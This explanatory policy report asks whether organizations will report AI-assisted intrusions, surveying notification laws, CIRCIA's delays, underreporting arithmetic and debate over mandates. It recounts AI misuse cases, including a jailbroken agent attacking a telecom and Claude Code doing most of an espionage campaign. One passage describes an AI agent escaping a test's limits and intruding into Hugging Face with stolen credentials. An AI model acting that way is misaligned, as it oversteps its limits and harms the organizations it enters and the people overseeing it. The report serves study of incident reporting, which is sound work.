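# Will organizations report intrusions carried out with AI assistance?

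## What counts as an AI-assisted intrusion and who must be told

An AI-assisted intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system in which an AI model did part of the attacker's work. The model may have written a deceptive email, suggested what a human hacker should try next, or run the commands itself. The steps are mostly the same as in other intrusions: find a way in, steal a password or exploit a software flaw, move from machine to machine, and copy or lock the data. AI changes who carries out these steps, how fast, and how cheaply.

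Measuring how much danger AI adds requires a count of AI-assisted intrusions over time. Much of that count has to come from the victim organizations, the companies and agencies whose systems the attackers entered. Notification laws require many of them to report incidents, but these laws differ considerably in what triggers a report and who must receive it.

Under the definition, the attacker must have gained access. If an AI model writes a fraudulent email and nobody falls for it, that is a near miss. The attacker must also have used AI to carry out the intrusion, so tricking a company's chatbot into revealing customer data does not qualify unless the attacker used a model to do it.

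### Three grades of assistance

In the lightest grade of AI assistance, the AI writes a lure (a message or web page that gets someone to hand over a password or open a file) or a piece of malicious code, and a person does the rest. In 2024, security researchers at the computer maker HP described a campaign against French speakers in which the scripts that installed the malware had comments in French explaining almost every line. Malware writers rarely comment their code so thoroughly, and HP concluded from this style that a generative model had probably written the scripts.

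In the next grade, the AI is an adviser. A human operator runs the attack but uses a model to help plan it, troubleshoot and choose targets. Amazon's threat intelligence team found an attacker using commercial AI services, including Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, to compromise more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate network firewalls in 55 countries. The Hacker News reported in 2026 that the security firm Team Cymru then traced the attacker's scanning to an address running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that combines AI with more than 100 security tools. An operator can take advice from such a platform or leave it to work through a target list. It is unclear from the published account which happened, so "adviser" is the minimum grade for this case.

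At the highest level of AI involvement, the AI is an agent that takes a long series of actions with tools and little human direction. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions in each campaign. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a jailbroken agent, one whose built-in refusals the attacker had bypassed, had run a two-week attack on a European telecom company.

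Real intrusions mix these roles, so the sensible rule is to grade each intrusion by the most independent thing the AI did. The grade also affects how visible the AI is. A well-written email looks the same in a victim's logs whether a person or an AI wrote it, while an agent working through a network at least leaves a trail of actions that investigators can study.

### Four audiences

Reporting an intrusion can mean four different things. Suppose an intruder copies the customer records of a retailer that is listed on a US stock exchange and sells in Europe.

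The retailer may have to tell a regulator, which is a report in the strict sense and may stay confidential. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a report covers the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the company's response.

An organization may also have to tell the people affected. Its letters to them usually explain which data the intruder took and what they can do to protect themselves. The description of how the intruder got in is often a line or two long. Some US states post copies of these letters online.

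The retailer may also have to tell investors. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the retailer judges the incident material, it must file a notice on Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing is public immediately and must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

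There is no general duty to tell the public. Issuing a press release or technical write-up is voluntary, though the letters and the securities filing may already reveal the intrusion. The retailer can meet all its legal duties without telling anyone outside the company that AI was involved, because none of the required contents above include the attacker's tools. India's list of reportable incidents mentions AI, but only as the target of an attack.

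### The main duties

The table lists the main duties, with the year of each text or the date from which it applies. CIRCIA, in the last row, is the pending US law for critical infrastructure.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws (all 50 states) | An unauthorised person acquires, or in some states merely accesses, specified personal data | Varies: often "without unreasonable delay", in many states with a limit of 30 to 60 days; California has had a 30-day limit since January 2026 | Affected residents; in many states also the attorney general |
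| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (2023) | A listed company determines that an incident is material | Four business days after that determination | Investors, through a public filing |
| GDPR (applies since 2018) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible; people at high risk without undue delay | Data protection authority; affected people where the risk is high |
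| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive (2022) | A significant incident at an "essential" or "important" entity | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | National response team or authority |
| India, CERT-In directions (2022) | Any incident of a listed type | Six hours after noticing it | CERT-In, the national response team |
| Switzerland, Information Security Act (duty since April 2025) | An attack on critical infrastructure that threatens operations, leaks or alters data, stayed hidden for long, or involves extortion | 24 hours after discovery | National Cyber Security Centre |
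| Australia, critical infrastructure law (2018, as amended) | An incident affecting a critical asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Australia, Privacy Act (breach duty since 2018) | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | Privacy regulator and affected people |
| CIRCIA (2022; final rule pending) | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

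What triggers a reporting duty matters more than the deadline, though deadlines get most of the attention. US state breach laws and the GDPR cover breaches of personal data, so an AI agent that maps a company's network and steals its source code and product designs may trigger neither. If the company is not publicly listed and runs no critical infrastructure, it may not have to tell anyone in the United States or the EU.

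The reporting periods also start at different points. India's six hours start when the organization notices the incident. The SEC's four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but an investigation can take weeks, so a shorter deadline can lead to a later filing than a longer one. An organization that reports early may not know whether an AI model was involved, because six or even 72 hours is very little time to find out.

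### Changes under way in Europe

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. LexBlog (2025) describes the two changes that matter most for data breaches. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to tell the regulator about a breach. They would also have to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk", whereas they must now report any breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk".

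An extra day would make little difference to the number of reports and might even improve their contents. The higher threshold would matter more. "High risk" is already the test for telling affected people, so the proposal would largely end the reporting of breaches that only the regulator now hears about. One might expect to find early and clumsy uses of AI among those lesser breaches.

The Commission also wanted a single European entry point for reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A presentation published by the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, listed five laws whose reports would go through it, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA (the financial sector's rules).

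The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. They kept the 96-hour deadline but rejected the single portal, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they prefer an entry point in each member state, to reflect differences between national laws. The plan also includes an EU-level information point and provisions for more uniform and cross-border notification, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). AI-assisted intrusions would be harder to count across Europe than under the original plan, because the count would have to combine 27 national collections.

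None of it was law when the governments agreed. Negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until the Parliament had settled its own position. Diario Sabemos stressed on 3 November that the 72-hour rule still applied.

### CIRCIA

The largest pending change is in the United States, where Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Until then, the government had mostly relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that this approach lost favour after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organizations through a tampered software update, and the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline.

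Under the law, a covered organization must report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The 72 hours start when the organization has a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. They can therefore start before the organization has finished its investigation, but not before it suspects an incident.

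CISA's 2024 draft covers any organization that exceeds the government's size limit for a small business and operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. It also covers certain others, such as hospitals, communications providers and some defense contractors, whatever their size. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, quotes Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks, who estimates that about 316,000 organizations are covered. About 72,000 of them are defense contractors and subcontractors who already report incidents to the Department of Defense. The draft requires organizations to keep logs and other evidence for two years, which could help investigators check later whether AI took part. CIRCIA also gives legal protections to those who report.

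Industry commenters told CISA that its definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to another Wiley note, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. They also objected to the number of companies covered and to handing over sensitive information. Overlap is another concern, since one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Federal contractors will still face another duty under separate rules, close to completion in October, that will give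 them 72 hours to report breaches involving certain sensitive but unclassified information (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

The objection about low-impact reports applies to an agency trying to warn the next target, because handling many minor cases is a burden. But someone measuring how AI use spreads would want many of those cases in the data.

CISA has repeatedly missed target dates for its final rule on incident reporting. It published a draft in April 2024, and the final rule was due by October 2025. Two months before that deadline, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026. CISA missed that target too, after a shutdown of its parent department disrupted its schedule, and the government moved the date to September. The final rule went to the White House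 for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

Even if the rule had been approved and published the day after that date, it would not have bound anyone before January 2027, because a major US rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. CISA had not released the final text when the rule went for review. The scope and triggers described here come from the 2024 draft and may have changed.

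### From intrusion to statistic

A legal duty to report affects only one of the steps between an AI-assisted intrusion and its appearance in the public record. If that record depends on victims, an intrusion appears in it only when the victim notices it, someone recognises that AI was used, the organization reports it, and somebody publishes the case and says that AI was used. The published number is therefore the true number multiplied by the share of cases that pass each of these four steps.

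The following figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Start with 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions.

| Stage | Rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the intrusion | 60% | 600 |
| Someone recognises the AI use | 20% | 120 |
| Organization reports it | 40% | 48 |
| Someone publishes it with the AI part stated | 50% | 24 |

If a strict new law doubled the reporting rate to 80 percent, the published count would rise to 48. If better forensic work instead tripled the recognition rate to 60 percent, the count would rise to 72. Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them by the same factor has the same effect, but a lower rate has more room to rise. With the other three unchanged, perfect noticing would bring the count to 40, perfect publication to 48, perfect reporting to 60 and perfect recognition to 120.

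Victims may still report AI-assisted intrusions without recognising that AI was involved. If they report the other 480 noticed intrusions at the same 40 percent rate, the authorities receive 192 more reports. The authorities would then hold 240 reports of AI-assisted intrusions, only 48 of which mention AI.

The model is crude in two ways. It treats the rates as independent, but a destructive intrusion is probably more likely than a quiet one to pass every stage, so destructive intrusions would make up a larger share of the 24 published cases than of the original 1,000. It also leaves out disclosure by parties other than the victim. Amazon disclosed the FortiGate campaign and Anthropic disclosed the misuse of Claude Code, both without waiting for the victims to publish.

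Changes in the published count over time are even harder to interpret. If the share of AI-assisted intrusions recognized as such rose from 20 to 60 percent from one year to the next while attackers' behavior stayed the same, the published count would triple.

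## Four answers to whether organizations will report

Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how to get AI-assisted intrusions recorded, largely because they disagree about why most cases go unrecorded. Some expect a legal duty to report to bring cases to light. Others expect companies to comply formally with such a duty but reveal little. A third group would rely less on victims to report, and a fourth would make reporting safer for them. Most of these arguments concern intrusions in general or failures of AI systems, so they apply only partly to AI-assisted intrusions.

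### Organizations will report if the law compels them

One reason to make reporting mandatory is that a company considering only its own interests will report less often than would be best for everyone. A company that reports an intrusion spends staff time and faces legal risk and embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to the companies the same attackers would have hit next.

Chris Butera, a senior cybersecurity official at CISA, said that the agency uses reports to spot new campaigns and warn potential targets. "One organization's detection is another's protection," Mascellino quotes him as saying. The deadlines are short because a warning is useful only while the attackers are still at work. The preamble to NIS2 gives a similar reason. The directive requires more than one report because the early ones help to stop an attack from spreading and let the victim ask for help, while the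 later, fuller one is for drawing lessons.

AI agents strengthen this argument because they let a small group attack many organizations at once. The group that misused Claude Code targeted about thirty, and a quick report from the first victim might have helped the others.

Defenders of compulsory reporting also argue that only a government can get a complete view of intrusions. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, R. Taj Moore argues that with full information, the federal government can find patterns across industries, charge criminals and respond to hostile states. Moore calls adequate reporting "indispensable", partly because it helps to measure whether every other defensive policy works. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a government can deter future attacks only if it learns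 of past ones soon enough. Heritage adds that information often gets stuck inside the government even after a company reports, citing the Colonial Pipeline attack.

At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said that without CIRCIA, incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). He also wanted the government to support the many organizations that cannot afford to respond to attacks themselves.

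The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) and the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share data on attacks, had earlier urged CISA to finish the rule as soon as possible. They warned that companies would keep supporting the duty to report only if they got something in return. They said CISA could provide help for the organization that reports, quick warnings to similar organizations, and analysis of long-term trends. They accepted an exemption for small and medium-sized firms but conceded that it could leave CISA short of data on attacks against those firms. That gap will matter more if AI makes it worthwhile to attack firms that were once too small to bother with.

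### Compulsion brings late, thin and evasive reports

A duty to report does not remove a company's reasons for keeping quiet. Suppose that reporting an intrusion would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, that the penalty for hiding it is $20 million, and that the company puts its chance of getting caught at one in five. If caught, it pays both sums. Silence then costs $6 million on average (a fifth of $30 million), which is less than the $10 million cost of reporting. To make reporting cost less than silence, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty above $40 million, or investigators would have to catch more than one in three companies that hide intrusions. These figures are invented, but they show why it is hard for any mandate to get companies to report a theft of source code that no customer will ever notice.

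A company can also legally reveal very little by concluding that an incident was not material, or not "substantial", and so did not have to be reported. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods argue that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach in a way meant to keep its findings from plaintiffs, and discourage investigators from putting conclusions in writing. Nobody then has much reason to record that the intruder used AI.

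Short deadlines can leave reports with little detail. Miller (2021), testifying for the technology industry on the bill that became CIRCIA, asked Congress to allow at least 72 hours and to limit the reporting duty to intrusions that the victim had verified. Congress settled on 72 hours. The Institute for Security and Technology supports the rule but expects many organizations to know little about an incident by then, so it wants a web portal where they can keep updating their reports.

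Critics also complain that overlapping rules waste effort. *Last Call at the “Star Wars Bar”* (Brooks and Lesmes, 2022) recounts an interview in which Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared the federal rules to the "Star Wars bar", where the film's mismatched creatures gather. *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) uses a federal council's figures to count 45 reporting requirements across 22 agencies, only three of which accept another agency's form. Eight agencies have requirements for the financial sector alone, and a company in aviation could face 11 requirements. Some bank security executives told surveyors that they spend 30 to 50 percent or more of their time on regulatory compliance, though that includes audits and other paperwork as well as incident reports. When the same few people investigate the intrusion and fill in the forms, they have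 less time to work out whether an AI model was involved.

Healey and Dab think much of this overlap has no good reason behind it. State breach laws all exist to protect residents' data, yet their deadlines for giving notice of stolen health information range from one day to 90. New Jersey requires companies to tell the state police before consumers, while Virginia requires them to tell the attorney general and consumers at the same time. The SEC chose a four-day deadline because it already used one for other material events.

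The critics mostly propose narrowing and merging reporting duties. HackerOne's *Report Smarter, Not Harder* urges CISA to require reports only of incidents that cause meaningful harm, for example to operations, public health or national security. HackerOne, which connects companies with outside researchers who look for flaws in their systems, also wants protection for researchers who find flaws without an invitation. In early 2026, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, CISA itself asked for examples of incidents that should not count and for ways to accept another agency's report in place of its own. Healey and Dab suggest a clearinghouse that would forward a single report to every agency that needs it.

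Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asks more broadly how effective a rule can be if it takes two or three years to write and the technology has changed by the time it applies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He was talking about regulating AI, but the long wait for CIRCIA is a good example of the delay.

### Victims are the wrong people to ask

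If victims cannot see that an attacker used AI, neither threats nor promises will make them report it. The victim has its own logs, but the attacker's prompts and the model's replies are on the attacker's machine or the AI developer's servers. People who make this argument want to build the record of AI-assisted intrusions from what AI developers, security firms and internet scanners observe.

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, shows how much can depend on the developer. *The Courtesy Regime*, a newsletter essay by harmoniousdiscourse, recounts that Hugging Face published a candid notice on 16 July 2026. An intruder had taken internal credentials and spent several days mapping the company's systems. Hugging Face thought that an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know which model it used. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agent was its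 own. The agent had escaped the limits of a test, so this was not a criminal's attack. The case supports only part of the argument, because Hugging Face did recognise that AI was involved, though it could not find out whose model it was.

Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, make the general case for using developers' records. Developers already hold much of the relevant information about their systems, and they could reveal new risks sooner by sharing it with government, industry and civil society. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, think developers are not enough, because signs of an AI incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on a model, none of which sees everything. They conclude that detecting incidents requires many kinds of observer,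 including affected people, whose complaints can reveal harms that automated monitoring misses.

A security firm that investigates intrusions at many companies is one such observer. It can notice the same odd code or the same server in several of those intrusions, as HP's researchers and Team Cymru did when they examined attackers' tools.

Internet scans do not depend on anyone reporting an intrusion. A scanning company sends requests to addresses across the public internet and records which software answers. If an attacker leaves the control page of an AI attack tool open to the internet, the scan can find it even if no victim has noticed an intrusion. Censys, which sells scan data, searched for ARTEX, an open-source tool in which a language model probes systems for weaknesses and attacks them with little human help. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 computers running exposed copies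 and linked the tool to malicious activity by several groups. A week later, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools*, argued that such tools show the limits of secondhand intelligence, meaning information gathered and passed on by others, and that first-hand internet scanning is essential.

Censys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its argument does not depend on that interest. The more serious problem is that a scan counts tools, not intrusions. Some copies of ARTEX may belong to security testers working with their clients' permission, and a careful attacker will hide the control page from scans.

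Relying on developers also raises the same question, because they too have to decide whether to report. A developer that discloses misuse of its model reveals that the model is useful to criminals. *The Courtesy Regime* criticizes the dependence on voluntary disclosure in its subtitle, "Everything we know about AI containment failure, we know because someone volunteered it".

Some would therefore require AI developers to report instead. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that Congress should require AI companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators, according to Johnson. Two Democrats and a Republican had already published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would set up channels between AI companies and the government and impose civil penalties for violations. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another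 nonprofit, preferred to start with existing laws and pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can already investigate AI developers' security practices.

### People report when it is safe and useful

Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, thinks many companies avoid the bureau because they believe that "the FBI is somehow sharing information with regulators for regulatory purposes", which he says is untrue. *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bureau has responded by inviting the outside lawyers who advise companies during breaches to events that explain what it offers victims, including help with removing intruders from a network. The bureau also now leans towards sharing what it knows with victims early, even when waiting might help a later operation against the attackers.

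In this view, an organization weighs what it might lose by reporting against what it might gain, and the government can change both. Reassurance works only if it is true, so most proposals add legal protection. In 2023 a federal council asked Congress to exempt both mandatory and voluntary incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Officials argued that companies would be comfortable reporting embarrassing breaches only if the reports stayed private (Insurance Journal, 2023). Organizations that report voluntarily to CISA can already get some protection from disclosure.

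The Institute for Security and Technology supports the mandate but wants two further reassurances for organizations. It says CISA should promise not to penalise an organization for honest mistakes in a first report if the organization corrects them in time, and the government could also punish officials who leak reports.

Protection matters because a useful report can also expose the company to legal risk. It sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an account could be "just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor" as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Hoefer was writing about AI developers, but a lawyer for an organization that suffered an intrusion would see the same risk.

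Hoefer also argues for collecting near misses, because together they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, which a single accident can't. GovAI, a think tank whose work Hoefer cites, recommends that reporting schemes for advanced AI cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. Most notification laws apply only after an incident has done some harm or put people at risk, so reports of failed attacks by AI agents will often be voluntary.

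Aviation is the usual model. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A Belfer Center study of how cybersecurity might copy aviation concluded that the information technology industry had no strong process for drawing and publishing lessons from incidents. It concluded that in-depth investigations and statistics on near misses would both probably help, but that experiments would be needed to find out which methods work.

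Others want a mixture of duties and protections. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, follow a principle they call "trust but verify". They would require AI companies to publish more about their systems, and would protect whistleblowers and give outside evaluators a legal safe harbor. A system for reporting harmful events would track what happens once models are in use. They expect existing regulators to be able to handle some of the problems it uncovers, and they want it to show where no regulator has the power to act.

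Confidentiality makes a public count harder to get. A protected scheme might double the number of reports without changing the published total, because the agency that receives them cannot release them. Outsiders would learn something only if the agency published totals, or accounts with the identifying details removed.

### Deciding what a report is for

Jason Healey, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that attempts to reconcile the competing rules will fail until governments work out what decisions they need each report for. A report's purpose determines how soon it must arrive and what it must contain.

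Healey's earlier article with Dab distinguishes urgent needs for incident data from less urgent ones. When criminals disrupted Colonial Pipeline, the government needed to know at once so it could judge the danger to public health and safety. Insurers pricing cyber risk can wait weeks or months for data. CIRCIA applies its 72-hour deadline to urgent needs and to less urgent ones, such as assessing how well security controls work.

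The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, says that people in its field confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so design systems that suit none of them.

Tracking attackers' use of AI is slow work, so a report that arrives after three months with solid forensic evidence helps more than one that arrives on the third day with the cause still unknown. The early report is better for warning the next target. Healey's question therefore resolves part of the dispute over mandates, since CISA can be right that it needs quick reports even if its critics are right that they contain little.

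### The facts in dispute

Many people hold more than one of these views, as the Institute for Security and Technology does when it supports both a mandate and protection for those who comply. What still divides them is mostly a matter of fact:

- Do notification laws reveal intrusions that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or do they mainly add paperwork to cases that would have come out anyway?
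- How often does an organization that knows about an intrusion conceal it from the people it is supposed to tell? If concealment is common, even a well-drafted law may produce a poor count.
- Can victims tell from their own evidence that an attacker used AI?
- Do AI developers notice most of the misuse of their models, and do they report what they notice? They cannot watch an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately.
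- Do penalties frighten organizations into reporting, or into hiding intrusions more carefully?

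## Do notification laws bring more incidents to light?

Australia, Canada and Switzerland collected voluntary reports before they made reporting compulsory, so their regulators can compare the numbers before and after the change. Australia switched in February 2018, Canada in November 2018 and Switzerland in April 2025. In Australia and Canada, the number of reports rose severalfold within a year. The Swiss result is harder to interpret because the responsible agency had no separate count of reports from critical infrastructure before the duty began.

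### Australia and Canada

Australian organizations reported 964 breaches in the first full year of their notification scheme, which began in April, according to a summary by the law firm Maddocks, *OAIC releases Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month insights report*. (The OAIC is Australia's privacy regulator.) Security Magazine's *A Fourth of Data Breaches Attributed to Human Error* reports a 712 percent increase, which implies a little under 120 voluntary reports the year before.

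The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2019) received 680 reports in the first year of compulsory reporting, six times as many as in the year before. The earlier total was just over 100, according to Mondaq's *Once More Unto The Data Breach*. The regulator had expected a smaller rise, based on what happened when the province of Alberta made reporting compulsory.

Breaches themselves are very unlikely to have become six or eight times as common in a year. But the kind of incident that organizations reported also changed. The Canadian regulator received many more reports of breaches that affected only a few people, often just one. Of the 680 reports, 147 concerned accidental disclosures, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, 82 concerned lost papers or devices, and 54 concerned stolen ones, none of which are intrusions. The other 397 involved unauthorised access, but that category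 includes employees who looked at records they had no legitimate reason to read.

The law also brought in more reports of deliberate attacks. About a quarter of the Canadian reports, or about 170, involved phishing, impersonation or similar tricks. That is more than the regulator received about breaches of every kind in the last year of voluntary reporting.

Publicity probably contributed to these increases. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, broke in March 2018, and the GDPR took effect in May. Some companies might have reported more that year even if reporting had been voluntary, but publicity alone seems unlikely to have produced increases this large.

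After the jump, the numbers levelled off. Australia's regulator received 1,112 notifications in 2024 and a record 1,205 in 2025, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. The 2025 total is only 25 percent above that of the first full year, almost seven years earlier. Canada's regulator counted 693 reports from businesses in the year to March 2024, about the same as in the first year reporting was compulsory.

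Even the slow Australian growth may not reflect more attacks. The OAIC attributed the 2024 total, a record at the time, partly to organizations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches. The half-yearly figures also vary widely. OAIC's *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025* reported 532 notifications, a fall of 10 percent, and the full-year total implies 673 in the second half. Anyone looking for the effect of a new AI model in these figures would see a decline and then a surge, though second halves are usually higher. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) explains that when a breach affects several organizations, each may send its own notification. An attack on one supplier can therefore look like many attacks.

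### Switzerland

The Swiss reporting duty is closer to AI-assisted intrusions because it covers attacks on critical infrastructure and not only breaches of personal data. The Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Informationssicherheitsgesetzes* (2022), the government's case to parliament for the law, explains why officials gave up on a voluntary system. Operators of critical infrastructure had exchanged information with the government since 2004, but this relied on personal trust, which officials could not build with every company now under attack. Reports therefore came from a small group of companies, and the government thought this could distort its view of the threat. Other companies had little reason to join because they received the warnings anyway.

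Just before the duty began, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, or BACS in German) received 62,954 voluntary reports in 2024, mostly from members of the public, according to its *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). It did not say how many came from critical infrastructure. After the duty began, it received 222 compulsory reports by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Three other NCSC publications make it possible to estimate how many arrived in each quarter: *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025), *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) and *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026).

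| Quarter | Compulsory reports (approximate) |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 77 |
| July to September 2025 | 87 |
| October to December 2025 | 58 |
| January to March 2026 | 103 |
| April to June 2026 | 97 |

Operators filed about 25% more reports in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier. Attacks may have increased, or more operators may have learned of the duty to report. The agency publicised the duty through industry associations and videos, and the number of companies on the online platform that hosts the reporting form grew from 1,100 to 1,600 during 2025. Fines became possible in October 2025, at the start of the quarter with the fewest reports.

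In 2025, about 18 percent of these attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic and are not intrusions because the attacker does not have to get inside.

Of the kinds of attack the agency counted both before and after the change, ransomware gives the most useful comparison, because most reports of it come from companies and other organizations. Ransomware locks an organization's files until it pays. The agency received 109 ransomware reports in 2023 and 92 in 2024, all voluntary. It received 57 in the first half of 2025, according to the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/1*, and another 57 in the second half, according to BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026). The total for 2025, the year the duty began, was 114, only five more than in 2023.

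There were 57 ransomware reports in the second half of 2025, the first full half-year under the duty, nine more than in the second half of 2024. About 10 to 13 of the 57 were compulsory, since ransomware made up between 7 and 9 percent of the 145 compulsory reports in that period. The duty could explain the whole increase, or none of it if the operators it covers would have reported anyway and ransomware attacks had become more common. The count rose to 79 in the first half of 2026, but the NCSC describes these as cases "reported and observed", so it may have found some of them itself.

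Ransomware may be a poor test of the law, because victims whose files are locked already have good reason to ask the government for help. A duty to report might make more difference for intrusions that cause no obvious disruption. Swiss operators were also more used to reporting than most, and the NCSC attributes the law's smooth start to trust built over many years. A duty produces fewer additional reports where many operators already report voluntarily.

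The agency says operators have complied and reported within 24 hours, but its figures don't include operators that kept an intrusion secret.

Switzerland's data protection commissioner keeps another count, which had reached 455 breaches for 2026 by late October, according to Swissinfo's *Data security breaches rise in 2026* (2026). Adding the two totals could count some intrusions twice, because an intrusion that exposes personal data may have to be reported to both authorities.

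### When reports rise but the reported share falls

Suppose attackers break into 1,000 organizations one year, and 200 of those organizations report it. The next year attackers break into 2,000, and 300 report it. Reports have risen by half, but the share of intrusions reported has fallen from 20 percent to 15 percent. An official who saw only the reports might credit the notification law with an increase that was caused entirely by the rise in intrusions.

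The change in the share of incidents reported is the growth in reports divided by the growth in incidents, here 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. In Canada, reports grew sixfold, so the share would have stayed the same only if breaches had also grown sixfold. Even if breaches had doubled, the share would have tripled. The later Australian figures look much less encouraging, because the share fell if the number of breaches that organizations should have reported rose by more than 25 percent between the first full year and 2025. That seems quite possible, given how much ransomware grew in those years.

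Even when a law does raise the overall share of breaches reported, it may not bring to light more of the serious ones, which matter most. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 minor breaches and 100 serious ones each year, organizations might report 20 of the minor breaches and 50 of the serious ones under a voluntary scheme, 70 in all. Under a compulsory scheme, they might report 370 minor breaches and the same 50 serious ones, 420 in all. Reports would grow sixfold, as they did in Canada, but half of the serious breaches would still go unreported. The Canadian figures on social engineering suggest that the actual change there was better than this, but they do not show how severe the newly reported attacks were.

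### Large differences between European countries

EU countries with similar economies produce quite different numbers of reports per head, even though the GDPR applies in all of them. The table combines figures from the law firm DLA Piper for the year to late January 2025 (the Netherlands, Germany and Poland) with national regulators' figures for 2024 (Ireland, France and Italy).

| Country | Breach notifications (rounded) | Per 100,000 people (approximate) |
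|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 33,500 | 186 |
| Ireland | 7,800 | 145 |
| Poland | 14,300 | 39 |
| Germany | 27,800 | 33 |
| France | 5,600 | 8 |
| Italy | 2,200 | 4 |

Dutch organizations reported about fifty times as many breaches per head as Italian ones, and more than five times as many as German ones. There is no obvious reason why Dutch organizations would suffer that many more breaches.

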